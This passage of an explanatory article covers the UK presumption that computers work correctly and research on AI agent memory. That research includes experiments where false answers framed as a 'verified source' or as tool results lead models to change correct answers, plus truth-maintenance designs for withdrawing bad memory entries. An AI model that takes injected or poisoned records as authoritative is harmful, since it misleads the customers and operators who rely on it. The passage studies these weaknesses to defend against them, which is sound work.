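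Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. This was difficult for subpostmasters because Fujitsu held most of the evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal argues that the presumption was always questionable because the Law Commission had based it on incorrect conclusions.

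Restoring section 69 would not by itself solve the problem. A prosecutor could have offered a statement like Jenkins's as proof that Horizon was working properly, and a court might have accepted it. The section's test helps only if the court distinguishes evidence that records are unaltered from evidence that the software produces correct results.

The Ministry's call for evidence ran from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It proposed to reform the rules for evidence that software generates, including the output of accounting systems and AI, but not for material that a device merely captures or records. The reform would exclude emails, photographs, data extracted from phones and breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser also calculates its result.

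Under the proposal, an AI agent's memory would contain both captured and generated material. The email thread in the support case is captured, while the agent's note that the customer is on the enterprise plan is generated by software. The note would therefore get closer scrutiny than the thread, which is sensible because the mistake is in the note.

In its response, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said courts should not assume computers are flawless. According to Computer Weekly, the society wants regular review of computer systems and disclosure of their technical standards and performance. It also asked the government to consider similar safeguards for civil cases. Castleton's case was civil, so a reform limited to criminal trials would not have covered it.

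Baroness Chakrabarti's first amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have restored section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Baroness Kidron, who supported it, recalled that ministers in successive governments had rejected similar proposals, saying that computer evidence is now so common that the change would cause long delays. She argued that evidence used so widely should be open to challenge. The minister, Baroness Levitt, offered no immediate solution but asked peers to "leave it with me", and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 11 February 2026.

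Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a version that largely met the objection about delay. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, no reasonable challenge was possible, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. Most routine evidence would probably have qualified without a hearing on the software.

In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot read out comparisons that Levitt had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be both reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot remarked that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The French rule, as he described it, separates whether a record is reliable from whether it is unaltered, a distinction missing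 from the end of Jenkins's statement.

Arbuthnot had the impression that Levitt intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than change the law through the bill. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and the bill became law on 8 May 2026, according to UK Parliament (2026).

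The government's website now says the call for evidence was published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so any reform is up to its successor. As of early December 2026, the Ministry seems not to have published the summary of responses it promised or any new rules on computer evidence, and the presumption still appears to be in force.

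## Experiments on whether models believe records marked as verified

Researchers can give a language model the same false statement many times, change only how it is presented, and count how often the model repeats it. No comparable test is possible for a Horizon trial, because nobody can rerun one to find out whether the jury would have doubted the figures if the expert had never mentioned seals and sequence numbers.

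Two such experiments date from August and September 2026. In one, most models could usually answer trivia questions correctly until an added line attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In the other, a model could not know the right answer and received a false one as a record from a tool.

### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Each model first answered without help, then saw the same question with the line "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by the wrong option. No such source existed. Qwen3.5, for example, correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but switched to Saturn when the line named Saturn.

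The researchers counted how many right answers flipped this way. In a separate comparison, a user made the same wrong claim, introducing it with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is".

| Model | Right without the line | Right answers that flipped | Effect of the user's claim, compared with the source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 45% | 85% as large |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 65% | 26% as large |
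| OLMo-2-32B | 82% | 83% | About as large |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 83% | 75% as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90% | 63% | 19% as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 45% | No increase in errors |
| Grok-4.20 | 91% | 88% | 1% as large |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97% | 1% | Neither increased errors |

Many of the right answers that OLMo-3.1 gave up may have been lucky guesses, because it was right 47 percent of the time with two options to choose from, which is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 and Grok are better evidence because both were right more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 still gave up 45 percent of its right answers, and Grok gave up 88 percent.

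Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever flipped, but the scoring software could interpret only 77 percent of its answers, and the figure excludes the rest. Kumar and Chopra still consider it a genuine exception because the same prompt changed the other seven models' answers. If they are right, a model can be very good at trivia without deferring to a line like this.

Any added line might have distracted the models, so the researchers also varied how authoritative the line sounded. The weakest version was "One source suggests the answer might be", and the strongest cited the verified source. In all five models tested this way, the weakest wording caused the fewest flips and the strongest caused the most. Gemma-4 was wrong on 10 percent of questions without the line, and on about 13, 21, 66 and 67 percent with the four wordings, from weakest to strongest. Its error rate jumped with the third wording, the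 first to mention a verified source, and making that source sound more authoritative added almost nothing. However, the wordings differ in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the word "verified".

The comparison with the user has a similar weakness, because the user was only "pretty sure" while the source line expressed no doubt, and the two claims appeared at different places in the prompt. Kumar and Chopra ran a more closely matched comparison on three of the models. Both prompts quoted the same sentence from "the speaker", and an earlier line identified the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user. The models still favoured the wrong answer more often when the speaker was the verified source, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3.5, 34 for OLMo-3.1 and 50 for GPT-OSS.

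A wrong answer also misleads models more when its endorser is described as more expert. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 fairly small models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought a particular answer was correct. Without the line, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 percent of one set of medical questions correctly. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when the line said a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when it said a board-certified physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident.

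### Removing the "source" direction

Developers already train models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user asserts. If deference to a source works the same way inside a model, that training should reduce it too. Kumar and Chopra tested this on models whose internal workings they could read and edit.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts in which the verified source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for the same questions without an endorsement. The result, scaled to length 1, is the source direction *v*. Prompts with the user's claim gave a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction from an activation *h*, they subtracted the part of *h* that lies along it:

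*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the edit works the same way with two. If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), then *h* · *v* = 3 and *h*′ = (0, 4). The edit removes the component of *h* along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged.

The table shows how much each removal changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | When the source endorsed the wrong answer | When the user did |
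|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

In all three models, removing the source direction greatly reduced deference to the source, while removing the user direction had little or no effect on it. GPT-OSS agreed with the user more often after the source direction was removed, so the edit had not simply made it more accurate. The two effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

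The method did not work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing a control direction that represents the model's usual assistant persona reduced deference to the source about as much as removing the direction being tested, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that result. Gemma-4 followed the verified source readily, but none of the directions they tried reliably controlled whether it did.

The source and user directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small part represents who. They present this as an interpretation that their experiments don't prove.

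A model that has learned to disagree with its users may therefore still defer to a source. An agent's stored notes usually reach the model as retrieved material, not as a user's opinion, so a good score on a sycophancy test is weak evidence of how the model will treat them. Four models gave the wrong answer 83 to 98 percent of the time when the false endorsement was an inserted line, and 41 to 70 percent of the time when the researchers put it in a block formatted like a retrieved document. None of these tests involved an agent acting on the answer.

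Editing activations is not yet a practical remedy. In a related test scored on written answers, removing a similar direction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source from 43 to 5 percent, but OLMo-3.1's only from 83 to 64 percent. Some answers counted as repaired still contained the error, including one that stated Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then gave 1961 as its final answer. The researchers did not test whether the edited models could still learn from a correct source.

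### How far a mark should change a model's mind

Following a verified source is often sensible. In Mammen and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the right answer. Changing an answer because of a verification mark is a mistake only if the mark gave the model too little reason to do so.

Suppose a model is right 92 percent of the time on questions with two options, as GPT-5.4 was, and a source that is right 99 percent of the time contradicts it. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the model's own answer is right falls to

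(0.92 × 0.01) / (0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.99) ≈ 0.10

and the model should switch. Now suppose the contradiction comes from an agent's own note, and such notes are right 90 percent of the time, the figure used for *p* in the first section. The chance that the model's answer is right is then

(0.92 × 0.10) / (0.92 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.90) ≈ 0.56

and the model should narrowly keep its answer.

A phrase like "verified source" suggests the first situation. A valid signature on a note leaves the reader in the second, since it can't raise confidence in the note above *p*. A model that responded to "signature verified" as most of these models responded to "verified source" would trust the note more than the signature justifies. Kumar and Chopra's results give reason to worry about this, but they don't show that it happens, because "signature verified" is a narrower and more technical claim than the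 line they used.

### The same claim as a tool result or as plain text

The other experiment starts from a case much like the support agent's. In one session, an agent saves an unchecked conclusion that a customer is on the enterprise plan. When the agent asks about the customer in a later session, the memory store returns the note as a tool result, the type of message software uses to pass a tool's output to a model. The note now has an identifier and a timestamp and looks like the result of a lookup, although nobody has learned anything new about the customer. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether this change of format makes a model more likely to accept the claim.

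The test used Claude Opus 5 and a deliberately artificial task. The model had to give the code assigned to an item with a meaningless name. It could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or ABSTAIN if the conversation gave it too little information. The conversation included a record or statement that assigned a code to the item, and in most trials this code was wrong. Nothing else in the conversation indicated the right code, so the model could not have known when the record or statement was false. Bronder wrote the earlier messages, including the tool call and its result, and presented them as the conversation so far, without using a memory store.

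| Study | Where the false claim appeared | Wrong code chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 August) | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | A tool result with ten extra fields | 15 of 24 |
| 2 (13 August) | An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 (14 August) | A tool result | 57 of 60 |
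| 3 | Plain text in the same turn | 60 of 60 |

The first study was exploratory. The model accepted the claim from a tool result more than half the time but never from its own earlier message, which suggested that it was especially likely to believe tool results. For the second study, Bronder fixed the prediction and analysis in advance and repeated only that comparison. The difference appeared again, and chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction in about one in 200 such studies.

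However, the size of the effect varied. The rate for tool results halved in four days, from 14 of 24 to 7 of 24, with the same model name and settings. This could be chance, or the provider may have changed something without changing the model's name. The effect also seemed to depend on the code. In the first study, the model accepted a false SABLE from the plain tool result 8 times out of 8 but a false AMBER only twice.

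The first two studies also gave the tool result an advantage unrelated to its format. The tool result was the record that the opening message had told the model to retrieve, whereas nobody had asked for the assistant's statement. In the third study, Bronder removed most of this advantage. The opening message told the model to inspect two records, one from the tool and one in plain text, which then appeared one after the other in the same turn, with the same fields. The tool's record named the item in question in half of the trials, and the plain-text record named it in the other half.

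Bronder had predicted that the model would accept the false code more often from the tool than from plain text. The model accepted it from plain text in all 60 trials and from the tool in 57 of 60, abstaining in the other three. The prediction failed, but this doesn't show that the two formats influence the model equally, because tool results could not have exceeded plain text's 60 out of 60.

The most likely explanation is that the model used whatever the task told it to consult, in either format. Alternatively, the artificial codes may have made the task look like a test in which the model was expected to copy the record. Copying the record may also have been a competent way to do the task, since the model had no evidence that the record was wrong.

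None of these explanations is very reassuring for someone who runs an agent. A memory system retrieves a note about a customer because that customer came up in the session, so the model receives the note as the record to consult. On this reading, the model doesn't need to see a tool's formatting to believe the note.

Bronder's model never accepted a claim from its own earlier message, so labelling a note as a model's own work might make the model more cautious. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested such a label in *Position, Not Provenance*, using two small medical models that answer questions about scans. They took each model's own explanation of a scan, changed one clinical detail so that the explanation implied a different answer, and showed the model the same altered text under four labels.

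| Label on the altered text | LLaVA-Med changed its answer | MedGemma changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18% | 46% |
| "Evidence" | 38% | 47% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 27% | 46% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25% | 43% |

LLaVA-Med relied much less on text labelled as its own, but treated text attributed to a radiologist and to a student alike. MedGemma relied slightly less on the student's text than on the radiologist's, and no less on text labelled as its own. Both models relied most on text labelled only "Evidence", though for MedGemma the margin was just one point. A developer therefore can't assume that writing "you previously noted" in front of a memory entry will make a model rely on it less.

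How the researchers presented the text mattered even more for LLaVA-Med. When they inserted the altered explanation without a label, as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 74 percent of the time. When they labeled it "Your own earlier finding", the rate was only 16 percent.

### Ten extra fields and the status "unchecked"

The fourth arm of Bronder's first study comes closest to the records that designers of agent memory propose. It placed the claim in a wrapper with ten additional fields. One gave the record's status as "unchecked", and another contained a warning that retrieving a record does not verify it. A third was meant for a hash of the content but held only a placeholder, and the model saw no result of any check. The record gave the right code in 12 of the 36 trials in each arm.

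| Outcome | Plain tool result | With the ten fields |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a false record | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Accepted a true record | 11 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Abstained, over all trials | 11 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

With the wrapper, the model used far fewer true records but accepted no fewer false codes. Most of this contrast between the first two rows is probably luck, because true and false records looked the same to the model and both had the status "unchecked", so it had no way to reject the true ones in particular. With the two rows combined, the model accepted the record in 25 of 36 trials without the wrapper and 18 of 36 with it. The wrapper's warnings may have made the model slightly more cautious, but a difference of this size could also arise by chance.

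The study was too small to be conclusive. With 24 trials in each arm, it had a good chance of detecting a drop in false answers only if the drop was at least about 37 percentage points. It would probably have missed the effect of a wrapper that prevented a quarter of the errors.

The fields were also added all together, and in a different order from the plain record, so the result can't show what any one of them did. The status "unchecked" might have made the model more cautious while the hash field made the record look more official, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The plain record also came with warnings. One of its fields had the value "INFERRED", and the tool's description stated that its output was not verification, so the experiment compared a record with a few warnings to one with many more.

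Regardless of the experimental results, a status that appears on every record can change how willing a model is to answer, but it can't help the model tell true records from false ones. To do that, the status has to vary with something related to accuracy, such as whether the claim came from the billing system or an email.

Warnings may work better in other forms. In the Arcade.dev result mentioned in the discussion of software supply chains, one kind of contamination fell from 88.8 to 33.3 percent when the server put a preamble in front of stored context. Argha adds in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, the abstract of a conference talk, that the preamble also warns the agent that the context may be stale. A plain sentence at the start may be harder to overlook than a value among two dozen fields. But the abstract doesn't name the models, give the number of trials or define contamination,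 so readers can't tell whether the form of the warning explains the difference from Bronder's result. Argha also acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

### When the model could check

Before the first study, Bronder ran 144 conversations, 96 with a false claim and 48 with a true one, in which Claude Opus 5 also had a tool for looking up the right code. The model used the tool every time, got the right code and gave it as its answer, so it accepted none of the false claims.

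Bronder warns against comparing this with the 14 errors in 24 trials that followed and concluding that the checking tool prevented such errors. The two runs did not take place side by side, and the run with the tool also had different tool definitions, an invitation to use the checker and different instructions about when to abstain. Measuring the tool's effect would require randomly assigning conversations to have it or not, and keeping everything else the same.

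The conditions also made checking easy. Models could use the checker without penalty, it was never wrong, and each conversation concerned a single item. An agent with fifty notes in view and a slow billing system to check them against might check only a few.

Bronder discloses an earlier run but excludes it from the main results. In each conversation, the model had to answer questions about several items and could use a checking tool. It refused to answer in 11 of the 36 conversations. In the others, it accepted 14 of 16 false claims from plain tool results, 14 of 15 from results with the extra fields, and none of the 16 made in earlier assistant messages. Perhaps the model used its checks on items for which it had no record and accepted the records it had. The refusals make these numbers unreliable, but the results suggest that an agent with a checking tool may not use it on the right items.

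The 144 correct answers show that the model followed a reliable lookup rather than an unsupported record when it had both, which is the behaviour the support agent needed.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave a model the result of a real signature check on a false entry. Kumar and Chopra used the word "verified" without running a check, and Bronder's hash field was a placeholder. The other tests varied the name of the source or the wording of a warning. The experiments show that labels can change what some models believe, but not what a model concludes when software correctly reports that a false note is unaltered.

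An experiment to find out could use the support agent. Researchers would invent several thousand customers and give each one a plan in a billing system and a note in the agent's memory, with 90 percent of the notes correct at writing. Software would sign every note with a real key. It would then alter some of them without signing them again, making those notes false, and run a real check before the agent read each one. The agent would see a note together with one of five additions:

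| Shown with a note that passes | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How far the agent trusts notes by default |
| "Storage region: EU-West" | Whether any extra field makes a note look more official |
| "Signature valid" | The effect of the bare result |
| "Verified" | The effect of the shorter word that a product might display |
| "Unaltered since writing; accuracy not checked" | Whether exact wording prevents a misreading |

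Notes that failed would carry a matching failure message in the last three conditions. For each customer, the agent would estimate the chance that the note was correct. It would then choose whether to look up the customer's plan before deciding whether to promise a four-hour response. Bronder's model always checked when there was only one item and checking had no drawback, so the lookup should have a small drawback, such as a delay for the customer. A mark could do most of its harm by leading the agent to think the lookup was unnecessary.

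The researchers should also use two stores, one with 2 percent of its notes altered and one with 50 percent, and tell the agent the rate for each. By the formula in the first section, the agent's belief in a note that passes the check should rise to 0.90 in both stores, by 1.8 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second.

When a record passed the signature check, an agent that understood signatures would therefore become much more confident in it in the heavily altered store, but hardly more confident in the other. An agent that took a valid signature as proof of accuracy would have confidence well above 0.90 in both stores, and the excess would directly measure false authority. An agent that ignored signatures would seem sensible where tampering was rare, and its mistake would show only in the heavily altered store, so testing one store alone could be misleading.

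Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent in the share of false notes that led to a promise would take about 350 false notes in each condition, far more than Bronder's 24 trials per arm. With five conditions and two stores, that is 3,500 trials with false notes per model, plus the trials with correct ones. Software can run and score all of these trials without human judges because the billing system supplies the right answers.

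If only the word "verified" made models believe records too strongly, developers could fix the problem by changing the label. If "signature valid" had the same effect but the longer wording did not, developers would need to state the limits of each check beside its result. If the longer wording did too, the safest course would be not to show the model the results.

An operator can already take that last course. Software can check each signature, drop the notes that fail, and pass the rest to the model without mentioning the check. The model loses no useful information, because a "signature valid" mark on every remaining note would not help it choose between them. The operator still needs to see the failures, since they are evidence that someone has been altering the store.

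## Truth maintenance: storing the reasons for a belief so that it can be withdrawn

When a company corrects a false note in an agent's memory, the entries that other sessions derived from it remain unchanged. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program for this problem, which he called a truth maintenance system. The program stores the reasons for each belief, and when a reason fails, it identifies which beliefs have lost their support.

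By 1992, Doyle was calling truth maintenance "reason maintenance" (*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*). That name is more accurate because the program can't interpret its beliefs or compare them with the world.

### Nodes, reasons and labels

A node stands for a piece of information, such as the enterprise-plan note. A reason is a rule with three parts:

(*I*, *O*, *c*)

The system believes node *c* if it believes every node in list *I* and none in list *O*. If both lists are empty, *c* is a premise and needs no further support. Nodes the system believes are labeled "in", and all others are labeled "out". A node labeled "out" has no working reason behind it, but the system does not necessarily believe it is false.

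List *O* allows a belief to stand until something counts against it. The support agent could store its note with this reason:

({email thread}, {billing record shows another plan}, enterprise-plan note)

The note goes out as soon as somebody adds a billing record for the standard plan. If that record turns out to belong to another customer with the same name, withdrawing the record brings the note and everything that rested on it back in, and no session has to redo the reasoning.

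After each change, the system looks for labels that are consistent with every reason and give every "in" node a chain of support that doesn't run in a circle. Suppose an agent derives "this customer gets four-hour responses" from the note in one session. In a later session, it finds that entry and infers that she must be on the enterprise plan. The two entries support each other, and a program that only checked whether each had some support would keep both for ever. Doyle's system drops both once the email thread no longer supports the note. The system could also break the loop described earlier, in which an agent re-creates a deleted rule from records of its own actions, but only if the agent had stored the reasons at each step.

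### Withdrawing the enterprise-plan note

Suppose three later entries rest on the note. The October invoice shows that the customer paid but doesn't name her plan.

| Entry | Reasons | After the note goes out |
|---|---|---|
| A. This customer gets four-hour responses | The note, together with the company's service rules | Out |
| B. Send her tickets to the on-call engineer | Entry A | Out |
| C. This customer pays for the service | Either the note or the October invoice | In |

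Entry A is withdrawn because it depends on the note. Entry B depends on entry A, so it is withdrawn too, although it doesn't mention a plan and a search for "enterprise" would not have found it. Entry C loses one of its two reasons but is kept because the invoice still supports it.

Entry C survives because either reason was enough by itself. The entry "Her October invoice was for the enterprise plan" would need both the note and the invoice, so it would be withdrawn. An agent that writes only "sources: note, invoice" hasn't recorded whether either source is enough alone or both are needed, so the software can't determine whether to withdraw the entry.

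Doyle's system keeps one set of labels at a time, so it has to relabel its nodes to explore another possibility. Johan de Kleer of Xerox needed to compare several possibilities at once, for example when troubleshooting a circuit in which any component might be faulty. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) therefore labels each entry with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. If *T* is the assumption that the agent read the thread correctly and *V* that the invoice is genuine, entries A and B have the label {*T*}, while entry C has two sets, {*T*} and {*V*}. An entry holds whenever all the assumptions in at least one of its sets hold. When assumptions lead to a contradiction, the system records them as a "nogood", a combination that can't all be true. Once the billing record was added, *T* and the assumption that the record is correct would form a nogood, and the system could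 keep working out the consequences of each until somebody settled the matter.

### Five entries, one mistake

Suppose that over the next month an account summary, a sales handover, a renewal forecast, a weekly report and a draft contract all state that this customer is on the enterprise plan. The claim in each came from the note, so each has the label {*T*}, and if the agent misread the thread, all five are wrong. Their agreement would still look strong in a session that retrieved all five.

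Suppose the two plans were equally likely beforehand and an independent entry about a customer's plan is right nine times in ten. One entry naming the enterprise plan puts the odds at 9 to 1 in its favour. Five independent entries that agree would put them at 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. Five entries copied from one note leave them at 9 to 1, because the copies contain no new information.

Software that uses de Kleer's labels can detect the repetition by checking whether the entries share assumptions, but it can still overcount sources when the graph is incomplete. If the customer is wrong about her own plan and mentions it once by email and once by phone, the two entries look independent even though both repeat her mistake.

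### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people do not keep track of their reasons and should not try. In Feldman's (1989) summary of the argument, people generally can't remember why they came to believe something, and keeping a record would fill their minds with information they don't need. A theory that required them to keep track would imply that they should abandon most of their beliefs. Harman held that a person may keep a belief until she comes to think that her reasons for it were no good. This fits his broader rule that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", which *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes and disputes.

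Harman also cited experiments in which people often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Peter Gärdenfors, another critic of Doyle's approach, argued in 1990 that tracking sources is not worth the effort, since people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

Feldman replied that a new reason often replaces a forgotten one. He no longer knew why he had first believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were usually right and that nobody had recently corrected him. A belief that next Sunday will be sunny would be unjustified if it had no forecast or similar track record to support it. *Change in View* may also permit less than it seems to, since *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that even by Harman's standard, people who learn that their evidence was worthless have grounds to drop the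 belief. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that no account of belief revision can work without the arguments that support the beliefs.

Doyle's main reply was that a useful program doesn't have to reason the way people do. The system can also follow Harman's rule, because a programmer can give any belief a reason that holds until somebody challenges it. Doyle added that Gärdenfors had offered no analysis of the work involved. Gärdenfors's method ranks beliefs by which ones the system would give up first, and Doyle argued that a ranking detailed enough to replace the reasons would probably take at least as much work to keep up to date.

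The argument from storage has little force for a machine. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called Tether, in which each link to a reason takes about 80 bytes and the links make up 11 percent of the store. To write them, the memory-writing model has to process 21 percent more text.

A machine can store every reason using few resources, but the argument about clutter still applies to what the model has to read. Tether's software normally follows the links itself and hides them from the agent. When the researchers instead showed the agent the records behind each conclusion, it processed 55 percent more text and wrongly relied on outdated conclusions in 2.6 percent of the relevant cases, up from 0.3 percent.

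Feldman's reply also applies to an agent that has lost the source of a note, since the agent can still rely on the general accuracy of its notes, the *p* of the first section. That is no longer enough once somebody finds a specific mistake. Harman's rule then requires the agent to drop entry B because its reason was bad, but the agent can apply the rule only if there is a record of what entry B was based on.

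### Correcting a log that only grows

Nobody can remove the false note from an append-only log, but a system can withdraw a belief without removing anything. Doyle's procedure for resolving contradictions defeats an assumption by adding a reason to believe something on the assumption's list *O*, as the billing record did above. The procedure never deletes a reason, and Doyle notes that a system can express every change of belief by adding reasons.

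In a log, a correction can be a superseding entry, which states the right fact and names the entry it replaces. If the company knows that the agent misread the thread but hasn't yet looked up the plan, it can add a tombstone, which marks the note as withdrawn without replacing it. MemLineage's deletion marker works this way. The retrieval software has to check for either kind of entry before it passes the note to a model.

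The software can work out which entries currently count each time it reads the log. Tether does this and never stores the result. Storing the result in memory instead raised the agent's error rate from 0.3 to 2.0 percent, because the model that writes the memory then treated the stored results as if somebody had reported them.

Each fact also needs to be stored with the period during which it was true and the date the system recorded it. Database engineers call this bitemporal storage. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* recommends four fields for agent memory: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and which entry replaced it.

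Suppose the agent wrote the plan note on 6 October, made its promise on 27 October, and the company found the mistake two days later. The customer had been on the standard plan since January.

| Entry | Held | Recorded | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise plan | From 6 October, as the agent believed | 6 October | Entry 2 |
| 2. Standard plan | From 1 January | 29 October | Nothing so far |

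The software can look up both the plan the customer had on 27 October ("standard") and the plan recorded in the agent's memory that day ("enterprise"). The second answer explains the promise. The dates also solve a problem in Wright's ledger, where a correction dated "as of today" suggested that the customer had once been on the enterprise plan. Entry 2 applies from January, so the note was never true. If she had upgraded and then downgraded, entry 1 would have an end date instead.

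The superseding entry corrects only the note. Entry A has its own text, signature and dates, and only a reader who knows the service rules can see that "this customer gets four-hour responses" contradicts "this customer is on the standard plan". Software that retires an entry only when a newer one contradicts it will therefore leave entry A in use, and the agent can promise four-hour responses again after the company has corrected the mistake.

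Erasure is harder to reconcile with such a log, because laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a company to delete personal data rather than mark it as wrong. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that an invalidated entry can keep its past support, whereas deletion has to reach the source, the derived entries and any cached copies. Stored reasons help the company find all of these, although *MemShift* (2026) found that a record of what the agent had read only approximates what an entry depends on. If the log holds only hashes, as in Brömme's design, the company can delete the text. But anyone could guess an entry, such as "this customer is on the enterprise plan", hash it and look for a match, so the company should hash each entry together with a random number and delete that number too. The company would then lose its proof of why the agent made the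 promise, and the remaining hash may still legally count as personal data.

### Systems that record reasons

Tether applies Doyle's idea to an agent that publishes software, datasets and similar objects. In one simulated history, the user pastes a list showing that a library uses a model signed with a particular key. The agent checks the library, model and key, and records in its memory that all three passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key's owner has revoked it, and six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The memory still records that the library passed, which was true when written, and the user's revocation notice mentioned only the key.

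When Tether stores a passing verdict, it adds a list of the exact versions the verdict depends on. Before showing a verdict to the agent, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything behind the verdict has failed or has a newer version, Tether shows the verdict as unsettled, and the agent normally runs the check again.

The researchers compared memories on 720 simulated requests covering 2,903 objects. The middle column shows how often the agent published an object that no longer passed because something it depended on had failed.

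| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Facts without reasons | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, which gives facts validity dates | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Facts, with every verdict withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
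| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Without stored reasons, the error rate rose from 55 percent when the failure was one step away to 71 percent when it was three or more steps away. Graphiti keeps validity dates, but a revoked key doesn't contradict a statement about a library, so the dates alone didn't lead it to retire the old verdict. With A-Mem and Graphiti, the agent avoided most errors by rechecking nearly everything, which gives up much of the benefit of having a memory. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks.

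These histories stated each dependency explicitly. Another test replayed 24 real security advisories for libraries in the Go programming language. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent published 62 percent of the affected objects further down the chain if its memory stored no reasons, and none if it used Tether. When the user mentioned only a range of affected versions in passing, the agent published about two thirds of the directly affected libraries with either memory, because neither had recorded that those libraries had failed.

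Tether's users supplied the dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to recover them from conversation. A model proposes possible links between entries, then assesses whether the second entry in each link would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If the second would fail, the link is strict. If the first only contributes to the second, the link is weak, and losing the first can make the second uncertain but not invalid. The software withdraws an entry only when a strict link fails and no independent support remains.

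The researchers wrote 50 test cases for StateGraph and scored systems from 0 to 100 on how well they found the entries that a change undermined without flagging others. StateGraph scored 79.5, compared with 64.3 for the best existing system, CUPMem, and 49.8 for Mem0. When the researchers removed the search for independent support, the rate at which StateGraph wrongly withdrew entries rose from 5 to 21 percent. It would then lose entries like C, which the invoice still supports.

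The evidence for StateGraph is weak. The team no longer has a record of how many times it ran each test, and it ran no significance tests. On STALE, an outside benchmark that mainly tests whether an agent notices that new information has made a memory out of date, StateGraph scored 52.0 percent and CUPMem scored 51.7 percent.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the uncertainty about the links because people supplied them by hand. It gives each entry one of four states, from active to superseded, and keeps superseded entries for questions about the past. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address should no longer guide restaurant suggestions, but it is still the right answer to "where did I live before?" Across 300 questions, switching off the step that passes changes along the links raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be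 due to chance. Each case had only six old memories, so a model could often find the right answer without the links.

Yiqi Wang of the University of Southern Queensland led all three projects, and each team designed the main test for its own system. Tether has the strongest results of the three, but nobody outside the group appears to have reproduced them yet.

### When a model writes the reasons

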